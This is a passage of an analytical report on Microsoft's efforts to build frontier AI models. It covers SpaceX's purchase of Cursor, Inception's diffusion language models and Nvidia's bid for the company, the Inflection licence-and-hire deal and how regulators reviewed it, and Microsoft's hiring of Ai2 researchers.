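SpaceX announced its agreement with Cursor on 21 April 2026. It could buy the company for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for their work together. Some reports called the $10 billion a breakup fee, though SpaceX presented it as payment for the joint work. Cursor was reportedly hours from closing its $2 billion funding round at the time, and Quartz reported that the announcement surprised the prospective investors.

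SpaceX could offer the computing power Cursor needed. In a post about the partnership, Cursor wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". It could now use Colossus, the group of data centres xAI had built to train Grok.

SpaceX went public in June. It exercised its option to buy Cursor two trading days after its shares began trading, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026), and signed a merger agreement on 16 June. MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* reported that SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, after regulatory approval, and issued about 389 million shares to Cursor's owners. SpaceX paid entirely in stock, so the $60 billion price works out at roughly $154 a share.

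The approval does not show that Microsoft would have won approval too. Musk's AI business previously had few business customers, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Combining it with Cursor therefore removed much less competition than combining Cursor with GitHub Copilot would have.

Cursor continued to grow. It added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between the purchase and the end of September, ifeng (凤凰网) reported. At that rate, Cursor would bring in about $4.6 billion a year, more than twice the figure from the spring.

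On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it kept the agent harness that had made Cursor popular. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and carries out its commands. Grok Build also combined Cursor's editor with SpaceX's own terminal tool, which programmers use by typing commands.

### What it meant for Microsoft

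Microsoft lost access to Cursor's engineers and records, and a competing model developer gained them. In May Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten times as much total computing. The work would give its team the pre-training experience it had lacked when Microsoft was interested. In August Cursor described SpaceX's new Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two could build together, though it is hard to know how much of any improvement came from Cursor's staff or data.

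The purchase also created an opening for Microsoft. Developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model they used, according to Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026). That neutrality is harder to believe now that the product is named after its owner's model, Grok. In August OpenAI announced it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It later extended access without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and the product still supported models from Anthropic and Google. Customers who worry about losing a model they rely on may now consider GitHub Copilot, which also offers models from several companies.

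Losing Cursor probably hurt Microsoft's position in coding tools more than its 2027 goal. Microsoft still had to build a strong base model, and Cursor had not yet trained one from scratch. But SpaceX had shown how much it would pay for a promising AI company, and it was also interested in Inception.

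## Inception and its diffusion language models

Inception is a small Californian startup whose models draft many tokens at once and then refine them, instead of writing one at a time as most language models do. In May 2026 Microsoft was in talks to buy it, and Inception wanted more than $1 billion. By November the chipmaker Nvidia was close to buying it for a reported $500 million or more. Inception's method makes text generation much faster, which would help in Microsoft's products, but nobody has yet used it to train a frontier model.

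### The company and its founders

Professors Stefano Ermon of Stanford, Aditya Grover of UCLA and Volodymyr Kuleshov of Cornell founded Inception in 2024, and Ermon is its chief executive, according to IT之家's *消息称英伟达将豪掷逾5亿美元，收购“比ChatGPT更快的AI”公司Inception* (2026), a Chinese report on the Nvidia talks. They had helped develop text diffusion before they sold it. The method began to match ordinary language models in 2024, though only at small scale. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) cites three papers for this result. Ermon co-wrote one of them and Kuleshov co-wrote another.

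Microsoft was already connected to Inception through its venture fund, M12, which took part in the startup's $50 million seed funding round in late 2025. Inception also sold its Mercury models to Azure customers through Foundry.

The asking price of more than $1 billion was at least 20 times what Inception had raised in that round. SpaceX had also courted the company, which presumably helped Inception ask for so much. But Reuters's sources warned that Microsoft's talks with Inception might not lead to a deal.

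### How the model learns

Diffusion became popular as a way to generate images. During training, random noise gradually covers a picture, and the model learns to remove it. Words are harder to corrupt in this way, because a pixel can become slightly darker but a word can't become slightly different. Most text diffusion models therefore hide words instead, a technique known as masking. Training repeats four steps:

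1. Take a passage of text and pick a masking rate, *t*, at random between 0 and 1.
2. Hide each token with probability *t*.
3. Have the model estimate, for every gap, how probable each possible token is.
4. Adjust the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable.

The training measures the model's error, or loss, as follows:

*loss = average of (1/t) × the sum of −log p(correct token | visible text) over all the gaps*

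The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. Dividing by *t* makes light and heavy masking comparable, since a passage with a tenth of its tokens hidden has about a tenth as many penalties as one with all of them hidden.

A diffusion model trains with a random masking rate between 0 and 1, so it practises on everything from nearly complete passages to almost blank ones. This allows it to start with nothing and work towards a finished text. BERT, an older language model, also learned by filling gaps, but its masking rate did not span the full range.

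Some models use random words instead of gaps. Google's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, learns to turn random tokens into sensible text. It can revise any token at any stage, whereas a basic masked model never changes a token once it has filled the gap. Kuleshov and colleagues wrote that masked models usually train faster and predict text better, but models trained on random words are better at generating quickly.

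### How it writes, and why it is faster

To write, a masked model starts with a row of gaps. It predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps the ones it is most confident about, and runs again with those in place. The invented example below compares this with the ordinary method, autoregressive generation, for a sentence of eight tokens, including the full stop.

| Passes through the network | One token at a time | Diffusion |
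|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | She | She □ □ bread □ □ □ . |
| 2 | She sells | She sells □ bread at the □ . |
| 3 | She sells fresh | She sells fresh bread at the market . |
| 8 | She sells fresh bread at the market . | (finished after 3) |

The ordinary model takes eight passes because each pass produces one token. The diffusion model takes three, but could take more or fewer depending on how many tokens it accepts per pass.

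Longer answers usually combine the two methods. The model finishes one block of text by diffusion and then moves on to the next, so it doesn't have to know in advance how long the answer will be. It can also store its calculations for finished blocks and reuse them. The number of passes is then:

*passes = (length of answer ÷ length of block) × refinement steps per block*

DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens. If it took 32 steps over each block, a 1,024-token answer would need 4 × 32 = 128 passes. An ordinary model would need 1,024, or eight times as many.

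The diffusion model makes fewer passes but does more calculation. Each of those 128 passes works on 256 positions, or 32,768 in all, against 1,024 for the ordinary model. Diffusion is still faster because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, according to *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary model serving eight users at once does about eight calculations per byte. With blocks of 32 tokens, a diffusion model does about 256, so it uses most of the capacity that would otherwise be idle.

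This also limits the advantage. An ordinary model serving 256 users at once also does about 256 calculations per byte, which leaves little spare capacity for diffusion to use. The method is therefore better suited to a service where a few users want very quick answers than to one that can group requests from many users.

Filling several gaps at once can also cause mistakes, because the model chooses the tokens separately, and tokens that are each reasonable may not fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", which mixes "she sells" with "they sell". One remedy, remasking, hides some of the chosen tokens so that the model can choose them again with more of the text filled in.

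But remasking takes extra passes. In one experiment, a score for how closely the output resembled human writing rose from 0.40 to 0.66 when the number of steps increased from 1,024 to 4,096. An ordinary model scored 0.76, and masked diffusion without remasking scored only 0.04. These research models were well behind what Inception now sells, but the results show how a diffusion model can lose its speed advantage if it needs too many corrections.

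Developers can recover some of the speed by training a model on its own output to do the work of two steps in one. Each round of this training halves the number of steps, and developers can repeat it. This is a form of distillation, but it does not use another lab's model, so it would not conflict with Suleyman's stated reason for avoiding distillation at Microsoft.

### What Mercury 3 can do

Inception released the first Mercury in February 2025 and two larger versions in the autumn of 2026. The figures below come from Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* and its Mercury 3 announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*.

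| | Mercury 2.5 | Mercury 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 8 September 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| Speed on Nvidia chips | 1,107 tokens a second | 1,068 tokens a second |
| Text it can handle at once | 260,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Standard price per million tokens read | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Standard price per million tokens written | $0.75 | $0.70 |
| Rivals in Inception's comparison | GPT-5.6 Luna (on its low setting), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 |

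Mercury 3 scored higher than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks and ran four to eight times faster. It can write a 1,000-token answer in just under a second, while those rivals would take roughly four to seven and a half seconds. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) also lists GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, among the models Mercury 3 beat.

All of these rivals are small models built for speed and low cost. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell much more capable and expensive models, whereas Mercury 3 is the best model Inception has. One customer, TinyFish, which makes agents that use websites, compared Mercury 3 with a model from a stronger class, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. It found that Mercury 3 completed half of 50 live web tasks, significantly more than GPT-6.1-Sol. That is a good result for a fast model, but 50 web tasks are little evidence of how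 well it would handle mathematics, science or long programming jobs. Mercury 3 does not come close to parity on general benchmarks, the first test of Microsoft's goal.

It looks stronger on the second test, parity in products. AI coding tools already use a stronger model to plan the work and cheaper ones for small supporting jobs. The coding company Augment Code uses Mercury to shorten the record of a long session so that its agent can continue. Switching to Mercury cut the wait from about 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90%, with no loss of quality. GitHub Copilot could use a fast model in much the same way. A voice version of Copilot could also use one, because people notice even short pauses in speech. OpenCall, which makes phone-answering agents, got Mercury's typical response time down to about 0.17 seconds.

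Mercury 3's price is less of an advantage. Inception launched the model at half its standard price. Hiner (2026) calculated in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* that this made it as cheap as Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna for input and 35% cheaper for output. At the standard price, it would cost twice as much as they do for input and about 30% more for output. Ermon told Hiner that the company was working on changes that could make the discount permanent.

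### Could diffusion produce a frontier model?

In May, AI researchers told Reuters that diffusion could be unpredictable and that it was unclear whether it would work for the very largest models. Inception responded to the second concern in October, concluding that "text diffusion scales." It based this on Mercury 3, which had more than 40 times as many total parameters as Mercury 1 and scored three times as high on benchmarks as Mercury 1's "mini" version.

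This is good evidence that larger diffusion models are better, but much weaker evidence about frontier models, because Inception has not disclosed how large Mercury 3 is. Mercury 3 is 40 times the size of Mercury 1, so it would equal the 2.8 trillion total parameters of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 only if Mercury 1 had about 70 billion. Hiner suspected that Inception withheld Mercury 3's parameter count because it was fairly low.

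In September, Inception believed that Mercury 2.5 was the largest diffusion language model anyone had trained. The open LLaDA family goes up to 100 billion parameters, so Mercury 2.5 presumably has more than that, and Mercury 3 still more. However, total parameters may exaggerate the growth in computing. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) cites several projects that combine diffusion with a mixture of experts. If Mercury 3 does this too, its active parameters may have increased by much less than 40 times, which could help explain how it stayed as fast as its predecessor.

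Kuleshov was more cautious than his company had been in its announcement. In their October tutorial, he and his colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet trained a text diffusion model with as many parameters, or as much computing power and data, as frontier models.

#### The cost of training

Training is the main obstacle. A widely cited 2025 study found that a diffusion model needed about 16 times as much computation as an ordinary one to predict text equally well. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues, from Cornell and Amazon, revisited that figure by training about 1,700 small models of both types. They started with a method close to the earlier study's and then changed one feature after another.

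| Diffusion model and how the researchers scored it | Training compute, as a multiple of an ordinary model's |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored by the older method | 17.8 |
| Same models, scored in the order they really fill gaps | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, with separate parts for reading and refining | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 16, same design | 6.3 |
| Blocks of 8, same design | 4.6 |
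| Blocks of 4, same design | 3.0 |

The first improvement came from the scoring alone. The older method tested the models on filling gaps in random order, which they never do in use. The other improvements came from design changes. Using separate parts for reading and refining reduced computation, because finished and hidden tokens no longer all had to pass through one large network. Writing in blocks, and then in smaller ones, made the diffusion model more like an ordinary language model. With blocks of four tokens, it works mostly from left to right.

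A model that writes in blocks of four tokens can produce at most four tokens per pass, so the cheapest version to train has the least speed to gain. Blocks of 32 allow much larger speedups but cost nearly eight times as much to train.

Kuleshov helped supervise this study, so it isn't independent of Inception. Research done without Inception's founders has been less encouraging. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo et al., 2026) found a gap of about 14 times for masked models and 23 times for models trained on random words. Another study found a gap of 20 times for a form of diffusion that turns tokens into continuous numbers. Both studies used the older scoring method, which accounts for some of the difference.

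The gap might close as models grow, but there is little sign of that so far. Wang and colleagues described how the loss falls with training compute, *C*, by a simple curve:

*loss = a × C^α*

A more negative α means that extra computing helps more. The values were nearly the same, at −0.0618 for ordinary models and −0.0624 for the split design with blocks of 32. If both curves continued unchanged to 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, the example used earlier for a model with 100 billion active parameters, the diffusion model would still need about seven times as much computing. This is a very long extrapolation, because the study's largest run used 3 × 10²⁰ calculations, one 20,000th as many.

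*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte et al., 2025) gives a reason for more optimism. The team trained models of 25 million to 570 million parameters and found that the type of corruption made little difference when computing was scarce. When training text was scarce, models trained on text corrupted with random words improved fastest. Two other teams found that masked diffusion models eventually overtook ordinary ones when both were trained many times on the same text. Frontier developers may run short of good text before they run short of chips, which would make diffusion more attractive. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) advises developers to match their approach to the task rather than look for one that is always best.

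#### When the extra cost could pay off

A model that is expensive to train may still be cheaper overall if it is used enough. Suppose that an ordinary model costs 1 unit to pre-train and *G* units to run, including all the text it writes during post-training. A diffusion version costs *m* units to pre-train but produces *k* times as much text for the same money. It is cheaper in total when:

*G > (m − 1) ÷ (1 − 1/k)*

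On the same hardware, open diffusion models produce about 2.5 times as much text as ordinary models of similar accuracy. With blocks of 32, *m* is 7.8, so *G* has to be more than 6.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 11. The developer would have to spend over 11 times as much on generating text as on pre-training. A very popular model might reach that ratio, but the developer has to pay for training first. A method that multiplied the cost of pre-training would have made Microsoft's 2027 target harder to meet.

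Reinforcement learning, which is used in post-training, needs huge numbers of attempts at each task, and a fast model can produce them sooner. But the usual methods also need to know how probable each attempt was. For an ordinary model, this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model could have filled the gaps in many different orders, so researchers generally have to estimate the probability. Kuleshov and colleagues describe finding a method that keeps both speed and quality as an open problem. The researchers' worry about unpredictability, which Reuters did not explain, may partly refer to this.

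Developers can also avoid most of the extra cost of diffusion by taking a finished ordinary model and training it further to fill gaps. Google made DiffusionGemma this way from an ordinary Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. Nvidia converted models of up to 35 billion parameters for its Nemotron Diffusion family, which generates text two to eight times faster than comparable models at similar quality. These models can also switch back to writing one token at a time.

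Microsoft could probably have made the best use of Inception by having the startup's engineers build fast versions of Microsoft's own models for Copilot, without starting a second and much more expensive training programme. Microsoft would still have had to build the frontier model first. Inception's engineers could also have helped with the third test by adding to Microsoft's in-house skills, but they had no experience of training at the largest scale.

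### Nvidia's offer

In November 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy Inception for at least $500 million, citing three people with knowledge of the discussions (*Nvidia Nears Acquisition of Diffusion AI Developer for More Than $500 Million*). Neither company had announced a signed deal by early December, so Inception was still formally independent.

Nvidia was a logical buyer because it develops Nemotron, a family of open models that businesses and governments can use instead of closed ones, and already had diffusion versions of them. It wanted Inception's technology and staff for Nemotron, according to *英偉達洽談至少5億收購Inception* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. Nvidia had spent tens of billions of dollars on Nemotron, including several billion to acquire technology and researchers, and 星島日報 saw almost no sign that it would pull out. IT之家 reported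 that all three founders were expected to join Nvidia and that the team might also apply diffusion to robots. It was unclear whether Mercury would continue as a separate product.

The reported price is about half what Inception wanted in May, but the fall may be smaller than it looks. The $1 billion was an asking price that Reuters attributed to one person, and sellers often ask for more than they expect to get. The $500 million is a minimum, and Nvidia would pay bonuses on top if the new employees met certain targets. Even so, the price seems to have fallen while Inception was releasing its two best models. One possible reason is that Google and Nvidia had both published diffusion models that anyone could download, so a buyer no longer needed Inception to get started.

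Nobody has publicly explained why Microsoft did not buy Inception. 星島日報 reported only that Microsoft had earlier shown interest in a similar deal. Price is an obvious possibility, given what Inception was asking during their talks. Microsoft may also have decided that diffusion would not help it enough by 2027, especially after it released seven of its own models in June. Concern about regulators is a less likely explanation than it was for Cursor, because Inception had nothing like Cursor's share of a market where Microsoft was already strong.

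Missing out on Inception should hurt Microsoft less than missing out on Cursor. Much of the basic method is public, partly because Kuleshov and his colleagues keep publishing it, and Microsoft could convert its own models. Microsoft would not get the founders, or what they learned from making Mercury 40 times larger. But if Nvidia completes the purchase and M12 still holds its stake, M12 should receive a share of the money.

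## The researchers Microsoft recruited

Microsoft has staffed its model-building effort mainly by hiring people rather than buying the organisations they worked for. In March 2024 it hired almost everyone at Inflection, a startup unrelated to the similarly named Inception. In spring 2026 it took at least ten people from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. It has also recruited from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. Microsoft does not appear to have completed any large deal for an AI startup between Reuters's report in May 2026 and early December.

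### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own language models and used them to run Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a friendly companion. In 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*.

On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and much of their team. They joined a new division, Microsoft AI, with Suleyman as its head. Two days later, Hu and Varghese reported for Reuters that Microsoft would also pay Inflection about $650 million in cash. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) described the deal as similar to an acqui-hire, in which a company buys a startup mainly for its staff, "but without an acquisition". It was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a company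 pays to license a startup's technology and hires most of its staff, but leaves the startup independent.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, later examined the agreements. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists five parts:

1. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees.
2. It paid for a licence to Inflection's technology as it stood on the day of the agreement. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could license the same technology to others.
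3. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. It increased Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use the money.
5. It agreed that some of the former employees would give Inflection technical support for a transitional period.

The CMA kept the prices confidential. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* put the licence at $620 million, which leaves about $30 million of the reported total, presumably for the legal waiver. If Microsoft mainly wanted the team, it paid Inflection roughly $9 million for each of its 70 employees, on top of the pay it offered them.

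Inflection used the licence fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had put in, Reuters's source said. Not every investor can have received that much, because at that rate the $650 million fee would cover only about $430 million of investment, a third of what Inflection had raised in 2023 alone.

Inflection kept its name, its technology and Pi. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no plan to move Pi's users to its own products, and that none of the agreements transferred their data. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it announced a limit on free Pi messages to save computing power. *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (2026), a legal analysis published by the National Association of Attorneys General, describes Inflection as having "effectively unraveled without ever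 being formally acquired". The company survived, but most of the people who had wanted to build a personal AI for everyone now worked for Microsoft.

### Why Microsoft did not buy the company

Microsoft told the CMA that it already had Copilot, so it did not want much of what a purchase would have included, such as a second chatbot, Pi's users and another brand. It needed the licence because the people it was hiring knew Inflection's methods and might have exposed Microsoft to lawsuits by using them without one.

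A licence-and-hire deal can also avoid a merger review. The duty to notify US regulators applies to purchases of shares or assets. Hiring people is not such a purchase, and a startup that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology. Such deals therefore often escape review before they close, as the law firm Torys explained in *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026). In March 2026, the top antitrust official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the deals appear designed solely to avoid review, Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*.

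It is hard to know how much this mattered to Microsoft. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported its stated reasons "to an extent", but that some pointed to additional motives, which the CMA did not make public.

The main risk of this kind of deal is that employees can turn down the offer. Microsoft did not require a minimum number to accept, and some stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. A competitor could also have licensed the same technology. But the CMA noted that AI technology quickly goes out of date without people to develop it, so Inflection's was likely to lose value once most of its team had left.

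Other companies soon made similar deals. Amazon licensed technology from Adept and hired its founders in June 2024, and Google did the same with Character.AI that August. The amounts grew quickly. Google paid $2.4 billion in its deal with the coding startup Windsurf in July 2025, and that December Nvidia agreed to pay the chip designer Groq $20 billion for a licence and hired its founder. In a letter to the US antitrust agencies, three US senators called several of these deals "de facto mergers" (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026).

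### Why the UK called it a merger

The CMA opened a formal inquiry on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It first had to decide whether hiring people and licensing technology could count as a merger.

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, so a buyer can acquire one without acquiring a company. Acquiring "bare assets" does not usually count. To tell the two apart, the CMA asks whether the buyer got more than it could have got by hiring staff and buying equipment separately, and whether the extra benefit came from the way the assets had already worked together.

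Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. Employees had chosen to resign and accept individual offers, and they now worked on projects centred on Copilot. Inflection still owned its products and could decide what to do with them.

The CMA disagreed. It said Microsoft had gained a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", which could start on Microsoft's products immediately. Microsoft could not have got this by recruiting the same number of people who had not worked together. The CMA also noted that Microsoft had made the legal waiver a condition of its job offers, which makes the hiring look much more like one coordinated transaction than a series of personal decisions. It concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

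The deal also had to meet a size test. Inflection's UK revenue was too low for the revenue test, so the CMA used one based on market share, which requires the two businesses to have at least 25% of a market between them and the deal to have increased the buyer's share. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it considered that the 2019 investment in OpenAI had given Microsoft influence over the company. On that basis, Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of UK visits to a selection of chatbot websites in February 2024. Inflection's Pi contributed at most five percentage points, but any increase was enough to meet the test.

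Pi's small share then helped Microsoft, because the CMA cleared the deal on the grounds that losing Inflection as a competitor would make little difference. Pi was broadly as capable as many of its competitors, but it had struggled to gain and keep users, and others could easily copy its emotional intelligence. Inflection's business service was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers the CMA heard from saw anything that made its models more attractive than established alternatives.

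The CMA found that the deal was a merger, but a harmless one. Jackson (2024), in *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger*, pointed out that classifying the deal as a merger could allow the CMA to investigate similar deals in future. A company that hired the team behind a more successful product could not count on being cleared.

### The unfinished inquiry in the US

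In June 2024, the FTC began investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to take control of the company without a full review, according to Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC*. If it had, the FTC could seek a fine or try to suspend the deal while it investigated further. Microsoft said it was confident that it had followed the law. The FTC does not appear to have announced an outcome in the two and a half years since. It is also investigating more broadly whether Microsoft illegally monopolises parts of business computing. That investigation was speeding up in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026).

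Warren and her colleagues pointed out that if companies structure a deal to avoid notifying regulators, US agencies must disregard the structure and look at the substance. But applying this rule requires evidence of the companies' purpose, and Microsoft had at least one plausible commercial reason for not wanting to own Pi.

The agencies have since paid more attention to such deals. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, confirmed that the agency was beginning to examine them, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In June he told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at finding these deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were enough. The Department of Justice later began investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia's acqui-hire of Groq*.

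A second deal like the one with Inflection would therefore have been riskier for Microsoft in 2026 than the first was in 2024. That may be partly why Microsoft didn't license Cursor's technology and hire its engineers after deciding that regulators might object to a purchase. But Cursor was also growing fast and had little reason to agree.

### The group from the Allen Institute

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014 to do AI research for the common good. On 12 March 2026 the institute announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Later that month, GeekWire reported that he and three senior colleagues were joining Suleyman's organisation.

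| | Work at Ai2 | Other experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ali Farhadi | Chief executive from July 2023 | Co-founded Xnor.ai, which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million; led machine learning work at Apple |
| Hanna Hajishirzi | Co-led OLMo, Ai2's main family of language models | Helped lead a $152 million project to build open models for science |
| Ranjay Krishna | Led work on Molmo, a family of models that handle several kinds of material, such as text and images | Professor at the University of Washington |
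| Sophie Lebrecht | Chief operating officer | Co-founded the AI company Neon Labs; has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience |

Farhadi and Hajishirzi are also professors at the University of Washington, and all three academics planned to keep their posts there. In May, Bishop reported in *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering its Superintelligence team* (2026) that at least ten people had moved to Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. The six new names were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski.

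Ai2 releases OLMo's weights, training data and code, along with the tools it uses to test its models, which allows other researchers to reproduce the work. Most developers of open models release only the weights, so others can use the model but can't see how it was made.

A team that publishes all of this has to understand every stage of making a model, from choosing the training text to testing the result. That knowledge suits Suleyman's policy of training from scratch without distillation. Cursor's engineers had much less experience with pre-training. Ai2 also had a reputation for getting good results with limited resources. That skill is useful to a larger developer too, because a more efficient training method lets it build a better model with the same chips.

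But Ai2 could not offer experience of training at the very largest scale. When Farhadi left, Bill Hilf, the chairman of Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Methods that work on a modest model may fail on a huge one, and the only way to be sure is to run an expensive experiment. Microsoft could have learned a lot about OLMo without hiring anyone, because so much of it was public. By hiring the researchers, it gained their judgement, including their knowledge of what they had tried and abandoned.

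Microsoft also gave the group work beyond pre-training. A spokesperson told GeekWire that its members were working on the Superintelligence team's core mission and on post-training. They probably had little influence on the base models behind Microsoft's June releases, because pre-training often takes months and the releases came less than three months after the first four hires became public. They had more time to contribute to October's MAI-Base-2.

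#### Why they left, and what it cost Ai2

Hilf said Farhadi wanted to do research at the extreme frontier, where companies were spending billions. Ai2's board had to consider whether that was a good use of charitable money.

Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was also replacing the institute's general annual budget with money for specific proposals. People familiar with the change told GeekWire that the fund, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions, was expected to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The foundation said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that it was still developing its own strategy. Even so, researchers who wanted to train bigger models had good reason to look for work elsewhere, whether or not Microsoft was hiring.

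The people who left Ai2 included its chief executive, its chief operating officer and the core team of its best-known project. Ai2 described the losses as "a small number of departures", which may be fair by headcount. It was still looking for a permanent chief executive in May. Its $152 million science project continued under Noah Smith, another University of Washington professor, and a new computing cluster for the project had just come online.

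Unlike Inflection's investors, Ai2 does not seem to have received any payment. Microsoft did not need to license models that Ai2 already gave away, or to compensate shareholders, since Ai2 is a non-profit and has none.

Other researchers may also lose out, because the group published its work in full at Ai2, whereas Microsoft has not released its frontier models openly. Farhadi told GeekWire in August that he was still "a big advocate of open source" and did not rule out an open release, but Microsoft seemed to have no plans for one soon. He also said the need had changed because there were now more credible open models from Western developers.

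### The March 2026 reorganisation

When Microsoft created its AI division in 2024, it assigned the former Inflection team, which knew how to build large models, mostly to improving Copilot and its other consumer products. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also prevented the team from training a frontier model for the division's first 19 months, until October 2025.

Microsoft separated its model research from Copilot in two steps. In November 2025, Simonyan, the division's chief scientist, and other leading researchers shifted their focus to the new Superintelligence team, according to Axios. Suleyman led the team but was still responsible for Copilot. Nadella removed Copilot from his responsibilities in March 2026, about a week before the first Ai2 hires became public.

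The change freed Suleyman from products with immediate problems, but it put some distance between the people who train the models and those who use them in Copilot. Microsoft could therefore take longer to find out where a model fails in ordinary office work.

By August, Farhadi headed the Superintelligence team as a corporate vice president, while Suleyman continued to lead Microsoft AI as a whole. GeekWire described the team as almost entirely focused on building Microsoft's own frontier-level models.

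Farhadi explained self-sufficiency differently than Suleyman had in April. He said AI was moving from an era of "frontier labs" to one of "frontier ecosystems", in which companies would compete on cost, reliability, specialisation and the ability to serve many customers. Bigger models with higher benchmark scores would matter less. He thought Microsoft was well placed because it already had data, software, computing infrastructure and large customers who trusted it.

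One example was a healthcare model that Microsoft was developing with the Mayo Clinic, using the hospital group's clinical data. Microsoft used the term "frontier tuning" for adapting one of its advanced models to a customer's work while keeping the customer's data and methods private. Farhadi argued that a specialised model that did the job as well or better at a fraction of the cost was "just a no-brainer".

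This is a good argument for parity in Microsoft's products, but it doesn't show that Microsoft can match the best general models. It also makes it easier to excuse a lag on general benchmarks, as Suleyman and Nadella did later in the year. But Farhadi said the team's priority was to build both general and specialised models of high quality. A specialised model still needs a strong base. When GeekWire asked him about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means."

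### What a hired team can and cannot do

Hiring a team that already works well together saves time because its members know who is good at what, share tools and habits, and have already made many of their mistakes while working for someone else. Training a large model involves thousands of connected decisions, so such a team can be more useful than the same number of brilliant individuals who haven't worked together. Suleyman had made a similar point when he criticised Meta's hiring.

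Recruiting researchers does not supply computing power. The Inflection deal was a partial exception because it also gave Microsoft access to computing clusters. But frontier training now needs far more computing power than a startup of that size could have provided, so Microsoft had to supply the chips itself. Ai2's researchers moved partly because Ai2 could not afford enough computing power.

Hiring researchers also brings in little data. Pi's conversations stayed with Inflection, and Ai2's training data was already public. Buying Cursor, which has records of how programmers work, would have brought Microsoft much more data.

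A hired team can also leave and take its skills elsewhere, although Microsoft would still own what the researchers built while they worked there. Its recruitment of both groups showed how easily an organisation can lose its researchers. Microsoft can reduce that risk by paying well, providing plenty of computing power and making sure that more than a few people know how its models are made.

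## MAI-Thinking-1, the first large reasoning model

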